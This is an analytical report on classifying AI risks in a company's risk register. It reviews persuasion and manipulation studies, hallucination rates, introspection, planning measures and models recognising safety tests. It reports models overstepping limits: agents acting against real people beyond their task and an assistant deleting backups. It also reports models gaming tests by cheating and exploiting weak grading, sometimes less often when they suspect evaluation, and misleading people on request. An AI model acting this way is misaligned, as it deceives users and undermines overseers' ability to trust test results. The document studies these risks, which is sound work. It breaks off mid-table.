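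A second reply is that some developers give themselves little benefit of the doubt. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. With Astra, it applied its most serious rating to a product it wanted to sell. That rating is evidence of good faith, though it is a single case. Treating models as over the threshold whenever tests can't rule it out may become less useful over time. If tests can never rule out an ability, every new model will be treated as having crossed the threshold, which will then no longer distinguish between models.

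Outside scrutiny addresses the problem more directly. The Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already qualified as a reference, or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The AI Office can assess whether a signatory is complying. But the company still appoints the pre-release evaluators, writes the tiers and makes the first decision about what is acceptable.

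Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk reports in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements.

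Both Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed going further. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It admits that this documentation cannot easily be as rigorous as its equivalents in aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would make a developer's reasoning easier to check, but someone outside the company would still need the authority to reject it.

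## Persuasion as a test case

Since 2023, OpenAI has classified persuasion first as a possible catastrophic risk, then as a matter for its usage rules, and later as a risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation", which regulators expect the company to manage. Over the same period, researchers measured the ability in experiments with more than 100,000 participants, so the classifications can be checked against evidence.

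### How the classification changed

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. A model reached the critical level for persuasion if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest. The news site The Decoder connected the persuasion category with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

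In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. It explained that the framework deals with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which of its five criteria they failed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle these risks through the Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing AI-generated content.

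Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, inferred that persuasion had failed the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He saw some sense in leaving out harms that people can fix as they go, but objected that persuasion can keep people from fixing them. People persuaded by a model may not see anything to fix, and a model at the old critical level could convince its users that it was harmless.

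Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher defended the change, arguing that terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion and that the risk is hard to test before release and more ambivalent than help with a chemical attack.

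Google did the opposite five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI also returned the risk to its documents, describing it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and giving influence operations and election interference as examples. It called its approach exploratory and suggested that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Its reasoning in 2025 was similar, so the EU Code is probably a better explanation for the return than a change of mind.

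The newer entries are also narrower than the one from 2023. Good teachers and doctors persuade people, whereas "manipulation" implies wrongdoing. A company that replaces "persuasion" with "manipulation" in its register has replaced an ability with a kind of conduct, and it then needs a way to tell manipulation from other persuasion.

### How persuasive models are

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions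 shifted it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Persuasion therefore depends on a developer's choices more than the word "emergent" suggests, even if no one made those choices to make the model persuasive.

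Newer models also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing, whereas the older ones in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis had no clear lead over humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with paid human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a model raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

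The models' lead seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

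Changed opinions are a poor guide to changed behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 people for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They found that conversations with AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The imaginary health-coach company tested only how many minds its coach changed, so it may know little about how many users would stop taking a medicine.

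A shift of ten points that mostly fades is far below the old critical level, which was the power to turn almost anyone against their own interests. That supports a low rating for the models tested, but it is a weak reason to stop rating them. The experiments also weaken the argument that persuasion is hard to test before release. However, researchers cannot ethically test severe harm, so a developer still has to estimate how much damage a measured shift in opinion would cause.

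### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

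One explanation is that falsehoods are persuasive. Another is that a model making many claims runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, which gives some support to the second explanation. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide clearer evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had models argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in one experiment and by 14.6 in another, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something else. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. They detected no weakening of the effect when the model only tried to inform, or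 when participants knew that it would try to change their minds, but the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also reports reductions in belief in new theories, in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk.

The same ability can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories discussed in them as false.

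| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary version | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction to be accurate removed most of the model's ability to promote the theories but little or none of its ability to refute them. Its ability to promote them fell partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less convincing than without the instruction. But it could still mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. For instance, a model might list real cases in which drug companies hid side effects but leave out the trials that found a particular medicine safe.

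A fourth experiment tested newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. It could clearly persuade people, so it differed from the other models in being less prone to mislead them on request.

### How often models manipulate and how often it works

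Google DeepMind measured these two things separately in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. A third of them read cards with one-sided information, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. For half of those who talked to it, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. For the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive.

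Propensity was the share of replies that contained at least one such tactic. In the conversations about public policy, it was 30.3% with the instruction to manipulate and 8.8% without it. Efficacy was the change in beliefs and behaviour compared with the cards. On public policy, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards on several measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instruction to manipulate did increase efficacy on some measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations do not show that the tactics caused the difference.

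The 8.8% figure is more useful for finding a defect because it describes manipulation that nobody requested. But reducing it to zero might leave efficacy almost unchanged, since the efficacy measure also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. The two figures belong in separate rows of the register, and both need separate tests for each market because results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) adds that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in real use.

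### Means, effect and context

Most researchers distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by the means it uses. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can examine, while manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation often works covertly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises a hidden goal that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

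A hidden goal alone is not enough to make persuasion manipulative. In the original conspiracy experiments, participants expected a neutral AI system, but the researchers had instructed it to change their minds. If any hidden goal counted as manipulation, the model manipulated them even if everything it said was true and relevant. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it seems to place little burden on an honest persuader, but it would not stop one who lies.

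The effect of manipulation works better as a measure of its seriousness than as part of its definition. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That threshold makes sense for a ban, but it would leave failed attempts to deceive out of the register. At the other extreme, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats any significant shift of opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation". Six models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time by that measure, but it would also count talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

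Context includes who is listening, how many people the system reaches and whether anyone can answer it. Context can make honest persuasion dangerous and manipulation worse, as Radsch's example of children suggests. But a lie is dishonest in any context, so assessing context cannot replace judging the means of persuasion.

### A coach that exaggerates

Suppose the health coach tells a smoker that she will die within five years unless she stops this week. Nobody could know that, but she believes it, stops smoking and is healthier as a result. The conversation had a good effect, but it was manipulative because the coach misrepresented the danger to get around her judgement. Akbulut and colleagues would call this a process harm without a harmful outcome.

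The coach's means of persuasion should decide this case, because the company cannot count on it to exaggerate only when that helps. It could also overstate a medicine's side effects and frighten a patient into stopping treatment. Users are unlikely to notice the exaggeration. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had made things up.

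Accurate arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as unrestricted ones, which weakens the case for tolerating a few exaggerations to reduce smoking. But smoking is a habit as well as a belief, so the company would need to test whether the same is true for smokers. If an honest coach helped 570 people quit and an unrestricted one helped 600, the company would have to weigh the additional 30 against all the users the unrestricted coach misled.

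### A truthful campaign aimed at millions

Suppose a campaign group runs a chatbot before a referendum. The chatbot announces its aim, makes only accurate claims and answers objections fairly. Five million voters talk to it, and one in 100 switches to the group's side. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so these 50,000 people move the margin by 100,000 votes.

No voter has been manipulated, and many may be better informed. Any objection has to be about context, such as whether the other side can afford an equally good system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever has the best models could gain influence, as could the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

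Training the model to be more honest would not change this outcome. OpenAI's limits on campaigning could change it, which is a good argument for handling this part of the problem through usage policy. But a usage policy covers only the company's own models. In the 2025 study, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the previous year, and a campaign could run that small model itself.

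### What is left after training

The three tests for a defect give different answers for the ability to persuade and for the ways a model uses it.

| Entry | Would a perfect version lack it? | Can the maker remove it and keep the purpose? | Does harm follow from it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model persuades better than experts | Disputed | In part: shorter, slower replies persuade less, but people feel they learn less | No, it takes an error, a bad aim or unequal access |
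| It lies or applies pressure without instructions to do so | Yes | Largely, on present evidence | Yes |
| It misleads people when told to | Yes, outside fiction and research | Largely, since GPT-5.2 usually refused | No, it takes someone to give the instruction |
| It misleads with true statements | Yes | Unclear, because each statement passes a fact-check | Yes |

Unprompted lying and pressure are therefore the clearest defects. Misleading people on request is less clearly a defect under the third test, though a developer has good reason to train it out too. Persuasive skill itself remains a risk source. None of the companies calls any of these a defect, so this classification is an inference from the tests.

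Most of the risk in the health-coach example could remain after retraining. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 complied with about 21% of the requests to promote a theory. If the retrained coach complied with the dishonest reseller at the same rate, the 12 cases of illness the reseller causes each year would fall to about 3. The 48 cases caused by the coach's own mistakes would remain, because those mistakes are not lies and training against manipulation does not improve the coach's medical knowledge. The total would therefore fall only from 60 cases a year to about 51.

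The company could close the rows on lying and pressure in its risk register once repeated tests showed that both were rare, but it would have to keep the row on persuasion open.

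## Self-modelling and planning as test cases

Self-modelling covers several abilities, whereas persuasion is a single ability that a model can use well or badly. A model may be able to represent and use facts about which of its answers are reliable or about what kind of system it is. It may also be able to report on its own internal workings or detect that someone is testing it. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another.

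Frameworks tend to group different self-modelling abilities together. The EU Code has a single entry for a model's ability to reason about itself, which includes detecting evaluations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists "situational awareness" as a dangerous capability alongside deception and power seeking. A company that copied either entry into its register might use the same row for an AI health coach that admits it doesn't know a drug and for one that behaves better when a regulator is watching.

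### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model with self-knowledge answers when it has the answer and otherwise reports that it doesn't. People notice this ability mostly when it is missing and the model makes up an answer. They call this hallucination, and registers usually record it as a fault. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes an early form of this self-knowledge, so the fault is that an emergent ability has not developed far enough. Under MIT's headings, this shortfall would fit "Lack of capability or robustness", while situational awareness appears in the neighbouring subdomain for dangerous capabilities.

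A testing company publishes regular figures on how often models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in six fields, including health and law. It defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

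Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave late October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The company also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Together, these figures show roughly what a model does with 100 questions. The numbers below come from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or so.

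| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Among these four, the models that gave more right answers also gave more wrong ones, and some of their extra right answers may have been lucky guesses. On this evidence, Carbon would give the health-coach company about 7 fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 for every 100 questions, but 12 fewer wrong ones. That is probably a good trade for questions about medicines, though the company should look at the health questions separately.

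Whether a model should guess depends on how heavily a wrong answer is penalised. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. The model should therefore answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

Let c be the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. When the two are equal, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. For a programmer whose software tests catch mistakes at once, c is close to zero and almost any attempt is worth making. For a drug dose, a company might set c at 19, and the model should then answer only if it is at least 95% sure. Many exams for AI models set c at zero, so a developer that trains a model to do well on them rewards it for guessing.

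This complicates the idea that hallucination is simply a failure of self-knowledge, because a model that judged its own reliability perfectly could still hallucinate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, such a model is certain of 60, 60% sure of another 20 and 10% sure of the rest. With c at one, it answers the first 80 and gets 72 right and 8 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 8 out of the 28 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 29%.

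A high rate can therefore mean that the model cannot detect gaps in its knowledge, or that it detects them but guesses anyway. The company can distinguish the two by having the coach rate its confidence in each answer and checking whether answers it rates 60% likely are right about 60% of the time. If they are, the model has the ability, and the problem is its propensity to guess.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher score on its overall intelligence index partly to fewer hallucinations. On this view, learning when to decline makes a model more capable. This is a problem for any register that treats more self-modelling as more danger.

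### What a model knows about itself

A model's knowledge of what it is includes the facts that it is a language model, that it has certain tools and that its training data ends on a certain date. An AI health coach needs these facts to explain that it can't examine a lump, or that it may not know about a drug recall from last month. Without them, it might tell a patient that it is a nurse.

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, tested 16 models on their knowledge of themselves and their situation. Models further trained as chat assistants did better than the versions without that training, but not on general knowledge. So developers partly produce this ability on purpose, and it is at least somewhat separate from general competence. The models are old, but the reason for the result still applies, since a company that sells an assistant has to teach it what it is.

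Introspection is a narrower ability. A model that outputs "I am a language model" may only be repeating its training material. To introspect, it would have to report something about its present internal state, and the report would have to depend on that state.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular idea, added it while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so lucky guessing is unlikely to explain the successes.

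In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching idea into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The answer evidently depended on the internal activity as well as the visible text, but the invented reason shows that a model can mix a real report with a false one.

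In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of the answer. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly about 32% of the time. The difference suggests that Llama had some access to information about itself that an observer lacked, but the method failed on more complex tasks.

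These results are one or two years old, and newer models may do better. At a 20% success rate, a company that relied on a model to report its own internal problems would miss four out of five. Better introspection would make such reports more useful. It could also make a model harder to check, but only if the model is dishonest.

### Recognising a test

By late 2026, several leading models often suspected they were being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's system card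 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes more signs of this awareness in that model than in its predecessor. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Establishing whether a model can tell tests from real use requires comparing how often it suspects a test in each. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 95% of ordinary conversations could barely tell them apart. If it also behaved well whenever it was suspicious, it would behave well nearly all the time, and its test results would be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. A model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 2% of ordinary conversations would be a much bigger problem. Both models would have the same entry in a register that records only how often a model suspects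 a test while being tested.

Whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its conduct matters even more, and a small experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

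The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The researcher also chose a change of wording that had looked especially revealing in earlier work, so the drop may be larger than usual. But other results support the findings. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a benchmark of such temptations, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It did cheat, however, on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice concludes that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

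*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models in the study made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

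Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. A single line may have had such an effect on Fable 5.2 partly because it mentioned behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. The models and tasks also differed, so the two findings do not really contradict each other.

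A test score may therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous in a risk register than it is. Suppose the health-coach company tests how often its coach claims to have checked a medicine when it hasn't, and estimates from the results that these false claims cause 7 serious illnesses a year. On the company's scale, that is a likelihood of two, which multiplied by a severity of four gives a risk score of 8. If the test understated the true figure by the same proportion as in peralice's experiment, there would be 34 illnesses a year, the likelihood would be four and the score would be 16. If the coach were instead like the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the company would have scored the risk too high.

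Developers can compare tests with other evidence. Hsu and Arnesen write that they are starting to track the gap directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. A company with only fixed tests should treat the possible gap as part of its residual risk.

### Measuring planning

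Researchers can measure persuasion by how much people change their minds, and they can check a model's self-knowledge against facts about the model. Planning is harder to isolate because it shows mainly in whether a model succeeds at longer tasks, which also require knowledge, technical skill and care.

The best-known measure comes from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It has the model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

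probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, and a model may finish the same task much faster.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80%. The 3.1 hours that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 is an 80% figure, so the improvement is larger than a comparison with the 59 minutes would suggest. Companies have released stronger models since then, and their horizons are probably longer.

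A model's horizon can lengthen without its planning improving. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each hour's worth of human work. An 80% success rate over 3.1 hours then implies a chance of about 7% per hour, because 0.93 to the power of 3.1 is about 0.8. If the developer halved that chance, the horizon would double to about 6.2 hours, even if the model made the same plans. This is a simplification, since good agents notice mistakes and recover from them, and recovery is part of planning.

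Tests of long office work have the same difficulty. In AA-Briefcase, agents carry out business assignments that end in spreadsheets, memos and presentations, and Artificial Analysis (2026) grades them on verifiable success, quality of analysis and quality of presentation. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating was 126 points higher than Argon's, while its presentation rating was 293 points higher and its analysis rating 120 points higher. Much of the overall improvement may therefore have come from tidier documents.

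There is some evidence that the model with the greatest general ability isn't always the best at long work. Carbon led Artificial Analysis's overall index in October, but three models from other companies beat it on AA-Briefcase. Those models might plan better, or they might write better memos.

A company could measure planning more directly by testing each step of a job separately. Suppose a job has ten steps and the coach gets each one right 95% of the time when tested on that step alone. If the steps were independent, it would complete the whole job about 60% of the time. A result of 30% would suggest that it loses track or does things in the wrong order, while 75% would suggest that it notices and repairs its mistakes. This method works only for jobs that divide into known steps, and a planner's most valuable skill may be finding steps that nobody listed.

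Because planning is hard to measure alone, a threshold for it would in practice be a threshold for general competence. This is another reason, besides planning's usefulness, that Microsoft treats it as an early indicator and most other developers test it as part of something broader.

### A plan and its goal

A model's ability to plan does not determine which goal it pursues, but registers often conflate the two under headings such as "agency" or "autonomy".

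Suppose the health coach plans a three-month programme for a smoker. It spaces out the nicotine patches, arranges a call for the week when cravings usually peak and changes the schedule after a relapse. Now suppose the company trained the coach to maximise weekly check-ins, and it learned to keep users checking in after they no longer needed help, which no one at the company wanted. It might delay the end of the programme or make a smoker less confident about managing alone. Better planning would make the harm worse, but a coach with the same goal would still be defective if it planned less well.

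Grey and Segerie draw a similar line between dangerous capabilities and misalignment. They describe misaligned systems as ones that "work exactly as programmed" but pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted. The coach fits this description, because the company did reward check-ins. The coach meets its specification if that means the reward the company wrote down, but has a defect if it means what the company was trying to achieve. The second reading is more sensible, since otherwise a maker could make any fault count as a feature by describing its reward carelessly.

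Grey and Segerie are less consistent about power seeking. They list it as a capability, but seeking power is a tendency and belongs in a different row from the ability to acquire money and access.

A plan can also go wrong even when the user set the goal. In GovTech's example, the assistant that deleted the backups pursued the right goal but ignored an obvious limit on how to reach it. For a register, this failure is closer to poor planning than to pursuing a goal nobody set, because a better planner would have considered what the user needed the backups for.

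It can be hard to tell whether an agent has formed a goal of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of hacking ability in which agents, in a small number of runs, took sustained action against real people "beyond the remit of their task". The institute had given them internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. Sustained action takes some planning, but the agents may have been pursuing the goal of the test without respecting its limits, so the incident is not clear evidence that they had a goal of their own.

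The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It had resumed most of the work by October. These changes addressed what the agents could access and how people supervised them, and did not require the agents to be bad at planning.

### The three tests for a defect

The table applies the three tests to each part of self-modelling and planning. As before, the last column assumes ordinary conditions of use.

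| Entry | Would a perfect version lack it? | Can the maker remove it and keep the purpose? | Does harm follow from it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses when it doesn't know | Yes, where mistakes are costly | Largely, since Gemini 4 Argon rarely does it | Yes |
| It knows what it is | No | No, an assistant has to explain its limits | No |
| It can report on its internal states | No | Probably, since few uses depend on it today | No |
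| It invents such reports | Yes | Unclear | Sometimes, if a user relies on them |
| It recognises tests | Probably not | Only in part | No, it takes a change in behaviour |
| It behaves differently when it suspects a test | Yes | Unclear | Yes, because its maker relies on the results |
| It plans long tasks | No | No | No, it takes an error, a bad aim or careless access |
| It pursues a goal nobody set | Yes | In part, though training may not fully succeed | Yes |

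Guessing about medicines is the clearest defect here, and it comes from too little self-modelling. Guessing would not be a defect in a model that suggests lines of code, because a wrong guess there wastes only a few seconds.

Recognising a test is the most disputable entry. A model recognises a test by drawing conclusions from its context, and a health coach uses the same skill to work out that a user is a child, is joking or is in danger. A developer might prefer a model that never noticed tests, but a perfect coach would be good at this skill and would behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test. It seems better to record a difference in behaviour between suspected tests and other use as the defect, and the recognition as a risk source that weakens the company's evidence.

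However, if a company cannot detect the difference in behaviour, recognition alone prevents it from showing that its product is safe. The company may then have good reason not to sell the product for risky uses, even though nobody has found a defect.

### One row or several

A single row could in principle cover an ability that is dangerous both when it is missing and when it is strong, much as doctors use a healthy range for blood pressure. A register could express such a range using Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for propensities, which has lower and upper limits.

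This works for guessing, because a coach that answers too readily gives wrong advice and one that declines too readily leaves people without help. Suppose that 24 of the 48 illnesses from the coach's mistakes come from guesses. The company cuts the coach's hallucination rate from 50% to 11%, and these cases fall in proportion, to about 5. But the coach now also declines some urgent questions that it could have answered, and 8 users fall ill while they wait for a doctor. The row should show a fall from 24 to 13. If it counted only wrong answers, it would show a fall to 5 and encourage the company to make the coach decline even more questions.

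The same approach fails for self-modelling as a whole. A model may know too little about its limits or be too good at recognising tests, but these are different quantities. A company could have both problems at once, and an average would describe neither. Planning has no obvious upper limit, because more of it nearly always helps with the task, and the danger comes from the plan's purpose or the model's access.

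A better arrangement is a parent entry for the ability, with separate rows beneath it for the events that could follow. This follows the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, who trace different harms from a single capability or affordance. When past data is scarce, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Such bands would suit an event such as a coach pursuing its own goal, for which the company has no recorded cases.

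| Row | Event | What the company measures | When the row can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modelling: limits of knowledge | The coach guesses about a medicine, or declines an urgent question it could answer | Wrong answers and needless refusals on fresh medical questions | When both stay within set limits |
| Self-modelling: recognition of tests | The company approves a coach that behaves worse in use than in tests | The difference between test results and monitored use | Not while approval depends on tests |
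| Planning: too little | The coach arranges a change of medicines in an unsafe order | Success on whole programmes compared with single steps | When whole programmes succeed often enough |
| Planning: put to a bad use | A reseller has the coach run a long campaign to sell supplements | Resellers' instructions and users' complaints | Not while resellers can instruct the coach |
| Planning: a goal nobody set | The coach prolongs programmes to keep users checking in | Programme length compared with users' needs | When monitored use shows no such pattern for a set period |

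The parent entry should record how the rows affect each other. If the company retrains the coach to reduce its situational awareness, it should test again whether the coach can still identify medical questions it can't answer reliably. How closely these two abilities are linked is unclear, so the company would need to measure this itself.

Splitting rows can also lead a company to overlook a large risk. On the health-coach company's scale, 60 cases a year score four for likelihood. If the company divided them into three rows of 20, each would score three. The cut-off in Khoo and colleagues' example is at least four, so the company would act on none of them. The parent entry therefore has to include the total number of cases, and the company should apply its cut-off to that total.

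## What each classification implies for controls

Every row in the health-coach company's register needs a control, and the row's heading usually suggests one. The table shows the usual control for each heading. This scheme is an inference from how the frameworks describe each kind of risk, since no framework prescribes all of it.

| Heading | Usual control | Who acts | Evidence that the control works |
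|---|---|---|---|
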